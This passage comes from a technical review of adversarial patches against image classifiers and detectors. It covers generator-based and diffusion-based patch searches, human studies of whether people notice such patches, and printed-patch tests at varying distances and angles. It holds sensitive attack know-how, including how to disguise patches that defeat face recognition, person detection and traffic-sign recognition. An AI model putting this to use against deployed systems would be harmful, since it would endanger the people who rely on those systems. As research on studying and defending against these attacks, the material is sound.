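4. Shift each number in the code by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 20 times. If the flower fools enough of the batch, test it on further photographs and keep it if it passes. Otherwise, start again with a new code.

The paper lists four flowers from this search, each covering 10 to 20% of the picture. Their targets were "custard apple" on VGG-16, "artichoke" on Inception v3, and "pineapple" and "conch" on WideResNet50. The search used only 100 photographs, but the flowers produced their target labels on 94.1% to 95.1% of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. The "conch" flower's rate stayed between 91.8% and 96.5% across nine different positions. These are white-box, targeted and universal attacks, and the large test set makes the rates unusually precise.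 But the rates are for flowers that had passed the selection in step 5, not for the average result of a search.

Random flowers had much less effect. When Doan and colleagues pasted 256 of them, covering about 20% of the picture, into 1,000 photographs, the classifier's error rate rose from 21.1% to 30.5%. Neither hiding the corner nor a general tendency to misclassify pictures containing flowers therefore explains a targeted success rate of 94%. Resemblance to the target may still help, since artichokes, pineapples and custard apples all have overlapping scales that look a little like petals. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a flower covering 20% of the picture also made a face-recognition model answer "Barack Obama" in up to 97.3% of cases.

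The flowers transferred less reliably. A flower made on SqueezeNet caused errors of any kind on WideResNet50 in only 36% of trials, not much more than a random flower did. Flowers made on WideResNet50 transferred better, with error rates above 60% on other networks.

Doan and colleagues also report a large win over Karmon's LaVAN patches, but not with flowers. For this test they let the attack change the generator's own parameters, which gave up the natural look and produced noise-like patches covering 2% of the image. They used Inception v3 and the same 14 target classes as Karmon and colleagues, with 100 images:

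| | LaVAN | Noise-like patches from the retrained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Target class, with at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 72.9% |
| Target class, looser criterion | 74.1% | 98.1% |

The paper labels the looser row "below 90%" confidence, which can't be literally true, because 72.9% and 98.1% add up to more than 100%. Karmon's 74.1% is the rate at any confidence. Pavlitskaya and colleagues cite the roughly threefold advantage in the top row without mentioning that the patches had stopped looking like flowers. The comparison shows that training a generator can be a good way to find small, strong patches, but it doesn't show whether natural-looking patches are stronger than LaVAN's.

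Hu, Kung and colleagues applied the same idea to object detectors in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. They searched the latent codes of BigGAN and StyleGAN2 for pictures that, when worn on clothing, would stop a detector from finding the wearer. They didn't have to train a generator, and with BigGAN they could choose the subject, such as a dog or a peacock.

### Changing BigGAN from the inside

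A generator builds an image in layers, and an attacker can change what passes between them. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did this with BigGAN in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, mainly by altering the outputs of its internal blocks, and found that slightly changing the generator's inputs also helped. They aimed more to find out which recognisable features mislead a classifier than to hide an attack from people.

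They tried several ways of placing the result. A "patch" attack pastes a generated square into a photograph. A "region" attack replaces a square block of activations inside the generator, so the change appears within a generated picture. A "generalized patch" attack starts with a region attack, cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most, and pastes that irregular shape elsewhere. Plain patches generally worked best.

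The search minimises the average of two losses over random images, transformations and positions, much as Brown's does. One loss is small when the classifier C gives the patched picture the target label. The other controls the patch's appearance:

L_reg = λ₁ · TV + λ₂ · L_fake(D(p)) + λ₃ · H(C′(p)) − λ₄ · L(C′(p), y_target)

TV is total variation again, and p is the patch on its own, enlarged to fill the frame. The other terms work like this:

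- **L_fake** is large when BigGAN's discriminator D judges the patch to be fake, so lowering it makes the patch more realistic.
- **H** is the entropy of the answer from another classifier, C′, which measures how undecided that answer is. If C′ splits its probability evenly between two classes, H is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it gives one of them 99%, H is 0.06. Lowering H makes the patch look like one definite thing.
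- **L(C′(p), y_target)** grows as C′ gives the target class less probability. The minus sign rewards this, so the definite thing should not be the target.

The search determines what the patch looks like, without anyone specifying it. For C′, Casper and colleagues used networks trained to resist small noise, which produced patches that people could interpret more easily.

The two losses seem to conflict, because the attacked network must classify the patched scene as the target while C′ must not classify the patch alone as the target. Size may help explain how one patch can do both, since the patch is much smaller in the scene than in the input to C′, and size can change what a network recognises. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" looks like a crane, and the attacked network also classifies it as a crane when it fills the frame. But the crane has some of a pufferfish's patterning and colour.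 Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch may blur the finer, crane-like details and leave the pufferfish-like ones more prominent. They concede that the more a patch resembles its target, the less adversarial it arguably is.

### A matched comparison with pixel patches

Few studies compare generated patches with patches made by changing pixels directly under the same conditions. Casper and colleagues did so on a ResNet50, with patches covering 1/16 of the image. They compared their full method with six reduced versions, which left out the generator, some or all of the disguise terms, or both. The version with neither a generator nor disguise terms amounts to Brown's method. All seven used the same random transformations and smoothing penalty, and started from a BigGAN-generated image.

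For each method, they made universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 "disguised" ones, which the ResNet50 did not classify as the target when given the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 source images and averaged the network's probability for the target class.

Brown's method produced the weakest attacks of the seven, and its share of disguised patches was the third lowest. The control patches were shrunken natural pictures of the target class. Their mean target confidence was 0.0024, barely above the 0.001 that each of 1,000 classes would get under an even split. Crops from the centres of such pictures did worse, at 0.0018. An ordinary small picture of the target therefore has almost no effect, so the generated patches must contain something more effective than a good likeness.

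A pixel search can produce any picture, including every picture BigGAN can produce, so the best pixel patch is at least as strong as the best BigGAN patch. The disguise terms add restrictions to the search, so they can't make the best patch stronger either. So if the version with fewer restrictions did worst, either its search got stuck on poor solutions or the selection put it at a disadvantage.

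The comparison discards patches that look like the target, which is a worry because a search with no disguise terms may produce such patches, as it did with Brown's toaster patch, and they are probably among its strongest. The comparison therefore measures the strength of each method's disguised patches, not of its patches in general. However, the version with a generator but no disguise terms still beat the pixel version under the same filter, which is the best evidence here that the generator itself helps the search.

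The shared smoothing penalty, which Brown's original lacked, may also have weakened the pixel method. The comparison covers only white-box attacks on one convolutional network. Its results are average confidences, not success rates, so they can't be compared with TnT's 94%.

In a separate transfer test, Casper and colleagues trained patches on an ensemble of other networks and tried them on the ResNet50. Many failed, but "a sizable fraction" of the 64 attacks reached a mean target confidence above 0.1. The ensemble included two noise-resistant versions of the ResNet50, so the target was not entirely unfamiliar. (They also printed some of their patches and photographed them beside real objects.)

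### A bee beside a traffic light

A patch that shows recognisable things suggests a reason for its success, but the suggestion may be wrong. People might see coloured balls in it while the network responds to some fine pattern that they don't notice. Casper and colleagues tested this with what they call copy/paste attacks:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, and generate patches that push pictures of the one towards the other, without the disguise terms.
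2. Look through the patches for features that resemble real objects.
3. Paste an ordinary photograph of such an object into pictures of the source class, and see whether the classifier makes the predicted mistake.

Patches that turned "bee" into "fly" contained coloured circles, which suggested trying a traffic light. In one example, the network was 55% confident that a picture showed a bee. With a photograph of a traffic light pasted in, it was 97% confident that the picture showed a fly. Similarly, patches that turned Indian elephants into African ones suggested trying a blue object, which also worked.

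No one optimised the pixels of the traffic light, so at least part of the patch's effect comes from a feature that people can see and name. This doesn't show how large that part is, because a generated patch may also contain hidden patterns.

The toy network from earlier, which averages evidence from 49 cells, helps explain why an ordinary object can be enough here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bee fills 20 cells, each scoring 3 for "bee" and 2.5 for "fly" because the two insects look alike. The totals are 60 for "bee" and 50 for "fly". An object on 4 other cells needs to add just over 10 units to "fly", or a little more than 2.5 per cell, which an ordinary object could supply. Getting the banana classified as a toaster took more than 15 per cell. If real networks behave at all like this, a patch need not dominate the scene when the source and target are similar, because the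 scene already supplies most of the evidence for the target.

This fits what they found when they generated pictures only to maximise the network's score for "fly", with no bee in view. Little in those pictures resembled a traffic light. Patches that turned traffic lights into flies also looked different from those that turned bees into flies. So the kind of patch that fools the network depends on what else is in the picture, which complicates Brown's idea that a patch works by being the most salient thing in view. That idea still seems reasonable for a patch that has to work on any photograph.

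The evidence is limited in places. A person chose the objects and could try up to ten photographs for most of the attacks. For each attack, the paper shows the 6 pictures out of 50 on which the target's confidence rose most. Casper and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept. They don't explain why this network treats traffic lights as evidence for flies, though the reason may have something to do with a fly's large, round, coloured eyes.

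### Patches from diffusion models

Diffusion models reached patches in 2023. The two methods below attack object detectors, so neither provides a success rate for classifiers.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Stable Diffusion, so the attacker describes the patch in words. The model first draws a picture from the description. At each update, the program adds noise to this picture until it is halfway to pure noise, then removes the noise in about three large steps using the same description. It pastes the result onto people in photographs, measures the detector's highest confidence that it has found a person, and traces the gradient back through the denoising steps to change the picture.

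The repeated noising and denoising is the main difference from a GAN search. Each time, the diffusion model redraws the patch to fit the text description, which tends to undo unnatural changes. A GAN search doesn't have this correction, so it must limit how far the code moves. Lin and colleagues report that the text is crucial for keeping the patch natural, and that the fresh noise helps the attack by giving it more directions to explore.

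Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats and searched over the noise from which it starts. A diffusion model expects this noise to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and may draw nonsense from anything else. They therefore add a penalty whose standard form is

L_kl = ½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

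where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the noise. The penalty is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1 and grows as either moves away. (The paper prints μ without the square, presumably by mistake, since that version would reward a negative mean.) The full loss also includes the total variation and non-printability penalties.

Diffusion therefore gives the attacker more control over what the patch shows, and produces better pictures than the GANs of the time. Lin and colleagues describe their attack's performance as "acceptable" and do not claim that it is stronger. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2023, so a patch made now could look more natural than these.

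### Does a natural look cost attack strength?

Hu and colleagues think that making a patch look more natural inevitably makes it less effective. They argue that a detector trained on many ordinary pictures can ignore most of the variations that occur in them, so the more a patch resembles an ordinary picture, the more likely the detector is to ignore it.

Their results on detectors support this. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score for how well a detector finds objects. They counted the detector's own detections on unpatched pictures as correct, so the score is 100% without a patch, and stronger patches lower it more. The table compares a plain grey patch, their strongest BigGAN patch for each detector, and the patch from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, which was made by adjusting pixels directly.

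| Detector | Grey patch | Best BigGAN patch | Pixel-made patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 28.8% | 22.5% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 22.6% | 12.9% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 42.5% | 39.4% |

The pixel-made patch did better on all six, even though the BigGAN column shows the best of seven patches each time. But the two differ far less from each other than from the grey patch, so the natural-looking patches keep most of the effect.

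Hu and colleagues could also adjust the trade-off between how natural a patch looks and how well it fools the detector. They limited how far each number in the code could move from zero, because BigGAN was trained to generate images from codes near zero. They made five patches with codes of different sizes and asked ten people to rank how natural they looked. As the codes grew, the patches looked less natural and the detector's score fell.

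A generator's limited range may also make it harder to produce a patch that withstands distortion. When Hu and colleagues tested patches under a full set of simulated distortions, such as rotation, blur and partial covering, the score was 63.4% for a patch made without them and still 60.4% for one made with all of them. They suspect that BigGAN may be unable to draw a natural picture that withstands all the distortions at once. But they didn't run the same test with pixel-made patches, so the task may be hard for either method.

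Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared both ways of using a GAN on the detector YOLOv3. They placed a patch at a fixed position to make the detector miss nearby objects, which is harder than covering a person with it. The mAP was 43.8% without a patch, 3.4% with a conventional patch and between 3.8% and 4.4% with generated ones. A plain black square also lowered it to 4.2%, so the scores for people alone are more informative: 80.3% without a patch, 55.2% with the black square, 32.0% to 46.0% with generated patches and 28.4% with the conventional one. Here the generated patches lowered the score more than the black square did, and the conventional patch was again the strongest. The test used only 45 pictures and the patches differed in size, so the exact ranking of the generated ones means little.

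They also found that a pretrained generator doesn't guarantee a natural-looking patch. They set BigGAN to generate a daisy, and after 7,000 rounds of optimisation the patch was completely black. Randomly varying the patch's brightness and contrast during the search prevented this. Training the GAN and the patch together was even harder. One version produced distorted pictures that had no effect on nearby objects, and another produced realistic flowers but was less effective than a conventional patch. Dunn and colleagues had found the same conflict between looking realistic and fooling the classifier when they trained a generator to produce whole images.

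Against classifiers, the main drawback of a natural-looking patch is that it has to be larger. Doan and colleagues found that their flower patches matched Brown's undisguised patch on VGG-16 once they covered more than about 10% of the image. Stronger patches than Brown's are possible, however. When Doan and colleagues gave up the natural look, they reached nearly 100% success with patches covering about 5%. On these figures, looking like a flower roughly doubles the area an attacker needs. Brown's tie-dye disguise more than tripled it, so a generator seems to need much less extra area to make a patch look like something else.

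## Which attacks look real to people?

Papers on these attacks use "realistic" in different senses. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who puts up a counterfeit stop sign that a classifier gets wrong. They require only that people still see a stop sign, even if it is smaller than usual or has a different font. A stricter standard is that nobody can tell the sign from a genuine one. A real stop sign with a panda painted on it fails this standard because the paint is visible, but people may still walk past it because painted signs are common.

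Recognising the class and failing to notice a change are both part of the formal definition by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*. If x′ is the attacked version of a photograph x, people must usually give both the same label, the classifier must get x′ wrong, and

|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

where R is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks, E is the average, and Δ is a tolerance.

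### Telling generated digits from real ones

The rater votes on Song's generated digits tested only whether people recognised the right class. Song and colleagues also showed raters an adversarial digit next to a randomly chosen real one from MNIST and asked them to pick out the artificial one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, raters did the same with PGD images, whose noise limits Song and colleagues had raised to 0.31 and 0.2 so that the images would often fool the two certified defences.

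| Defence under attack | PGD images picked out | Generated images picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Raters found the generated digits harder to spot than the PGD ones, but still usually spotted them. If raters guessed whenever they couldn't see the difference, a score of 76.8% means that they saw it in about 54% of pairs and guessed correctly in half of the rest. The same calculation gives 56% for the other generated digits, and 86% and 75% for the PGD ones. Many of the generated digits must therefore have been easy both to read and to recognise as artificial.

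The test didn't include digits from the same generator without an attack, so the raters may have noticed the GAN's general style rather than any effect of the attack. The comparison also favours the generator, because noise of 0.31 is very obvious and PGD would need much less noise to fool an undefended classifier.

Forced choices between pairs have an advantage over ratings, because one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. *TRIG* (2026), a study of image generators, uses them for this reason. It also includes two separate sets of real photographs as a control, since a strong preference for one set would indicate unreliable or biased judges.

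### Photographs altered by diffusion models

Song and colleagues expected generated attacks to become harder to spot as generators improved. Generators have improved a great deal, and *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites recent studies in which people were only slightly better than chance at telling AI-generated material from real. But people are still good at spotting attacked photographs.

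Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people rate how real images made by six attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist small noise looked. SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF change a photograph's colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 pictures from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The study excluded people who failed checks of colour vision, comprehension or attention.

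| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, attacked pictures | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people rated each attack's pictures within 0.2 points of real photographs. They used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a study may be too small to detect a difference that exists. All six attacks failed, and the smallest gap was more than five times the limit. Participants rated DiffAttack's pictures between "probably" and "definitely" modified, although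 the DiffAttack paper has "imperceptible" in its title.

DiffAttack mostly changes edges in the background, which can leave unnaturally smooth textures or damaged lettering. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly. This casts doubt on the usual practice of giving these images the original's label, although participants rated only how modified the images looked and didn't name the class.

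These results may overstate how noticeable the attacks would be in other settings. Participants had just seen examples of modified pictures and were looking for more. The classifier also resisted small noise, so the attacks had to make bigger changes than they would need to fool an ordinary classifier.

Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest that attacks that fool the classifier more often are also easier for people to notice, although the researchers conclude that there is no such correlation. Of the first six attacks, the least visible succeeded least often and the most visible succeeded most often. A seventh, GA-DMI-FSA, which they tested later and which had no access to the classifier's parameters, had a gap of only 1.01 but succeeded just 3.6% of the time. Across all seven, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is about 0.8. This is evidence of a trade-off between subtlety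 and success, but seven very different attacks are too few to confirm it.

### Spotting a patch

Luo and colleagues asked people whether pictures contained a synthetic patch and collected 102 answer sheets. They compared their method, AIP, with Brown's patch and PS-GAN, always putting the patches in the same place on a given picture.

| Picture | Marked as carrying a synthetic patch |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 12.15% |
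| With Brown's patch | 93.63% |
| With a PS-GAN patch | 89.90% |
| With an AIP patch | 36.96% |

The 12.15% for untouched pictures is a false-alarm rate. If the same rate applies when people miss the patch in a patched picture, they saw the AIP patch in about 28% of cases and Brown's in about 93%. PS-GAN's patches were almost as easy to spot as Brown's, so using a GAN isn't enough to hide a patch. AIP's patches may be harder to spot because its discriminator's input also includes the patch's surroundings, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this separately. They also don't report how long people looked or how many pictures each person saw.

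Dutta and Zhang report a much lower detection rate for their patches, which are made without a generator. Their 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of a clean and an attacked picture and could answer "left", "right", "both clean" or "both adversarial". They identified the attacked picture in 4.2% of pairs with Dutta and Zhang's patch, compared with 94.5% with patches from a comparison attack.

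The 4.2% isn't comparable with Song's 76.8%. Song's test forced people to choose, so someone who saw no difference would score 50%, but here they could answer "both clean" and score 0%. People with a faint suspicion may also have chosen "both clean" when a forced guess would have been right. But the same people under the same rules spotted the comparison patches almost every time, so Dutta and Zhang's patches are hard to see. Since these patches start from the picture's own pixels, they are more like noise confined to a small area than like a sticker.

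*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a GAN to make patches that suit their context. It counts a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people judge that it blends naturally into the scene. If each person has an 80% chance of accepting a patch, it passes about 68% of the time, but at 70% it passes about 38% of the time. The share of patches that pass can therefore differ a lot from the share of people who accept them.

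### Visible changes that look harmless

A patch can stand out from its surroundings if people take it for something ordinary. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, call a patch realistic if people mistake it for a real scrawl or logo. They make such patches by starting from an ordinary picture and limiting how much they change it.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests separately whether people recognize a sign and whether it looks harmless to them. Its 121 participants said which traffic sign each picture showed and answered the question "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" The question doesn't mention attacks, since doing so could have made people suspicious. The attack uses a diffusion model to add elements such as pandas, which, according to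 the paper, make the signs look like everyday artwork. People could find such a sign plausible and still realize that someone had added a panda to it.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) disguises the attack as natural damage to a traffic sign. The study's 32 participants rated these signs nearly as natural as real ones. Its significance test shows only that ratings differed between the methods in the study. Showing that the damaged signs look as natural as real ones would take an equivalence test like the one in *SCOOTER*.

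Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on cats to make patches against person detectors, and they report a naturalness score of 87.3%. They ran two surveys in which 30 people each scored the patterns, and one survey showed the patterns alongside pictures of real cats. The figure is an average score, not the percentage of people who were fooled. A pattern can also be a convincing picture of a cat and still look odd on a piece of cardboard held up to a camera.

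Claims that an attack looks natural often have little evidence behind them. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical-world attacks. Twenty of them claimed that their attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 included no experiment to check. Only five reported asking people, and their methods varied widely.

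Li and colleagues then had 126 people view simulated pictures of cars for 2.5 seconds each and rate how natural the cars looked on a five-point scale. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, and the most natural-looking of five attacks averaged 2.77. Changing conditions such as the lighting, distance or camera angle raised ratings by up to 34.73%, and some changes affected the ranking. An attack called UPC looked more natural than one called AdvCam overall, but less natural from 10 metres away and from certain angles. Researchers who test only one view could therefore find either attack more natural, depending on the view they choose.

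Studies also differ in how long people can look at each image. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), people saw each picture for two seconds before rating its flaws, while Fazlija's participants worked at their own pace. A two-second look is a reasonable test for something people drive past, but less so for a photograph they can study on a screen.

### What automatic measures miss

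Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a human study at about £215 per attack, and many papers use automatic scores instead.

One way to measure how real an attack image looks is to use the score from a GAN's discriminator, but the discriminator is itself a neural network that an attacker can fool. If the attack's search is designed to raise that score, as in the methods of Luo and Casper, a high score may show only that the search fooled the discriminator.

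A second classifier's confidence is even less suitable for judging whether a picture looks real, because it only measures whether the picture contains features of a class. Song and colleagues mention earlier "fooling images", which a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence even though they can consist of noise or abstract patterns.

LPIPS runs two pictures through a network trained on image classification and compares the network's internal responses. It measures how much the pictures differ, not how realistic they look, so a natural picture can score badly because a red car was repainted blue. *Synthesizing Photorealistic Images with Deep Generative Learning* (2022) says LPIPS sometimes disagrees with people because the networks rely on texture, while people pay more attention to structure. *An Analysis of Generative Methods for Multiple Image Inpainting* (2022) cites work by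 Kettunen and colleagues showing that standard adversarial attacks easily fool LPIPS, which is a serious drawback when using it to judge adversarial pictures.

FID scores a whole set of pictures, so a set can score well even if a few of its pictures look terrible. *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019) also notes that FID correlates poorly with people's judgments of how realistic pictures look.

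Fazlija and colleagues calculated a metric closely related to FID for their six attacks and got almost the reverse of the human ranking. NCF, the attack people spotted most easily, had the best score (147), and AdvPP, the least visible, had the worst (1,865). The number of pictures may explain part of this, since distances of this kind come out too high for small sets. NCF produced about 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP only about 240.

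Measures that score one picture at a time avoid this problem, but none of the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tried, including LPIPS, reliably matched people's ratings. The most consistent was TOPIQ, whose rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv but only 0.10 for AdvPP. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the pictures. It gave negative ratings to 89 to 95% of the pictures from four attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. The automatic ratings were therefore least reliable for AdvPP, the attack people found hardest to spot, though newer models may do better.

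Researchers still rely on computed measures of naturalness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to make patches against robot-control models, assesses naturalness with CLIP, the total variation inside the patch, and the colour difference across its edge. A blank grey square on a wooden table would get a perfect total variation score, even though people would easily notice it.

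### Does it matter if people notice?

Brown and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to hide a patch if nobody checks the input. They add that people who do notice one may not understand its purpose and may take it for art.

The argument is strong for websites that use a classifier to screen uploaded pictures and send suspicious ones to moderators. If a patch makes the classifier label a forbidden picture harmless, the picture is published without a moderator seeing it. Other users might report it, but only after it has been published.

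A visible patch is a weaker attack where someone is watching the camera. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), volunteers in front of a face-recognition camera held a phone near their mouths with a patch on its screen. In successful attacks, the system still detected a face but no longer matched it to the right person. A blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. The phone is in plain view, which doesn't matter at an unstaffed camera, but a border officer would probably tell the traveller to put the phone away, even without knowing about adversarial patches.

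On a road, a sticker may have to stay in place for days while many people pass it. Li and colleagues point out that people can easily identify and remove conspicuous attacks. But someone has to think the sticker is worth removing, and many street signs already have stickers. In the studies above, people were asked to examine pictures, often specifically for signs of tampering. The studies didn't measure how many passers-by would notice a patch unprompted or report it, so Brown's suggestion that people might take it for art is plausible but untested.

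## Which attacks still work after printing and in front of a camera?

A patch that a program pastes into an image file reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker designed it. A printed patch reaches it only as part of a photograph, and several things change it on the way:

- The printer swaps colours it can't mix for the nearest ones it can, and loses the finest detail.
- Distance makes the patch smaller in the picture.
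- A sideways view makes it narrower. From 45 degrees to the side, a flat patch looks 71% as wide as from the front, and from 75 degrees only 26%.
- The light changes its brightness and contrast, and may add shadows or glare.
- The camera adds blur and noise, adjusts the colours, and usually compresses the picture.

Distance matters more than one might expect. Take a camera that sees 60 degrees from left to right. At half a metre its picture covers a strip about 58 cm wide, so a 10 cm sticker spans 39 pixels of a classifier's 224. At 3 metres the strip is about 3.5 metres wide, and the sticker spans 6 or 7 pixels. Brown's patches had to fill about a tenth of the picture to work reliably, and a square patch 3 metres away would have to be 1.1 metres wide to do that. (A system that first finds an object and crops the picture to it is easier on the attacker, since a sticker on the object then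 keeps its share of the crop.)

### The first printed patches

Brown and colleagues printed their "toaster" patch on a standard colour printer in 2017 and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. VGG16 classified a photograph of the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and as "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. This was a white-box attack, because VGG16 was one of the networks they had used to make the patch. It was only a demonstration, and they reported no success rate over many photographs. They advise keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

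Brown and colleagues also tried the patch on Demitasse, a phone application that names objects, without access to its model. The patch had some effect, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest this may be because they hadn't optimised the patch for printing. That may be right, but the patch was both printed and used on an unfamiliar model, and patches often transfer badly to other models even without being printed.

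Casper and colleagues made 100 new patches with BigGAN, using all their disguise terms, and printed the ten with the highest average confidence in digital tests. They photographed each beside nine household objects, such as a backpack, a lemon and a pair of jeans. Their ResNet50 had recognised every object without a patch. With a patch present, it gave the target class an average confidence of 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318), more than half the digital average for the same patches.

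The standard deviation is so large for a scale from 0 to 1 that the results can't have clustered around 0.3. The patches probably had very little effect in many of the photographs and a large effect in others. The 90 photographs also reuse the same ten patches and nine objects, so they provide less information than 90 independent trials would. The results cover only the best tenth of the patches, tested on a network whose parameters the attacker knew.

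Doan and colleagues report much better results for the flowers they found with a GAN. They printed the flowers at 300 dots per inch without correcting for the printer's colours, then filmed them with an iPhone 6S at different places, distances and angles, and in different light. The network predicted the target class in more than 90% of the frames. In their examples, it classified a person with a flower as "Barack Obama" with 91 to 98% confidence, indoors and outdoors.

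This rate comes without a count of videos or frames. A count of frames would not help much, because ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second is 300 nearly identical pictures. If the patch works in one, it probably works in most, so a high share of frames can come from a few favourable camera positions. Doan and colleagues think the flowers still work after printing because they come from the distribution of natural images and work on any background. But they didn't compare flowers with pixel-made patches under the same conditions, and size is an equally good explanation, since some of their flowers covered up to 20% of the picture.

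### Seven objects from every side

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, ran a larger test of printed patches on seven objects: three traffic signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book. For each object they made one targeted patch, starting from a single view, with white-box access to a vision transformer. They printed the patch, stuck it on the object and took an average of about 305 photographs per object from many positions. The same transformer classified the photographs.

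They also tested whether two kinds of computer simulation could have predicted the results. The first, the usual shortcut, warps the flat patch to suit the view and pastes it in. The second, their own method, AdvScene, rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from ordinary photographs. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs so that a program can draw it from any position. AdvScene adds new blobs for the patch and holds them to the object's surface. The table compares the success rates.

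| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Patch pasted digitally | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
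| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All photographs | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of all photographs, a high rate for a targeted attack, but success depended heavily on where the photographer stood. Within a metre, the rate fell from 62.57% in front of the patch to 0.19% beyond 45 degrees. A rate of 0.19% is about one success in 500 photographs, so these close, oblique views must make up a large part of the collection. With fewer of them, the overall rate would have been higher.

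Digital pasting showed none of this collapse and predicted 59.85%. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch keeps much of its front-facing appearance, which a real one loses when seen from the side. But the printed patch did better than the pasted one in six of the eight rows, so digital tests don't always exaggerate. The overall figures of 51.72% and 45.26% are fairly close only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

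Between 1 and 3 metres, the patch did best beyond 45 degrees, at 66.89%, which doesn't fit the simple pattern for angles. Yuan and Zhang don't explain this, but it may be because the results pool seven objects, each with its own patch. If the photographs from that position mostly show objects with strong patches, the result reflects the strength of those patches as much as the angle.

AdvScene's predictions were within about 5 percentage points of the results measured after printing at distances up to 3 metres. Beyond 3 metres, its predictions were 15 to 17 points too high, so Yuan and Zhang rely on it only at shorter distances.

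### Which training steps help?

After checking the simulation, Yuan and Zhang used it to compare ways of making a patch. Their results come from reconstructed scenes rather than new photographs. The scenes are from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides.

Expectation over transformation, which trains a patch on random variations of the picture, made by far the largest difference. Patches made without it rarely worked away from the original view. Mild variations (rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%) helped only slightly. Strong variations greatly widened the range of distances and angles at which patches worked, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain.

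When the viewing angle changed, patches trained only on geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifts and size) did nearly as well as patches trained on the full set of variations. The full set held up better over different distances. Patches trained only on blur, noise and compression, or only on lower camera resolution, had a success rate close to zero from most positions. This makes sense if patches fail mainly because their shape and size change in the picture.

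The two printing penalties did much less. A stronger penalty on total variation, which favours smooth patterns, helped modestly at some distances. The non-printability score, which favours colours a printer can reproduce, made almost no difference at any of four strengths. Restricting the colours therefore barely weakened the attack, but the patches were only simulated, so the experiment can't show how much the restriction helps after printing. An extra penalty on the patch's L2 size also did little harm to the attack, so an attacker could use it to make the pattern somewhat less garish.

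Larger patches worked better than small ones but failed from the same kinds of camera position. Round and square patches performed similarly. Tilting the camera sideways weakened the attack only slightly, because it rotates the patch in the image without shrinking it.

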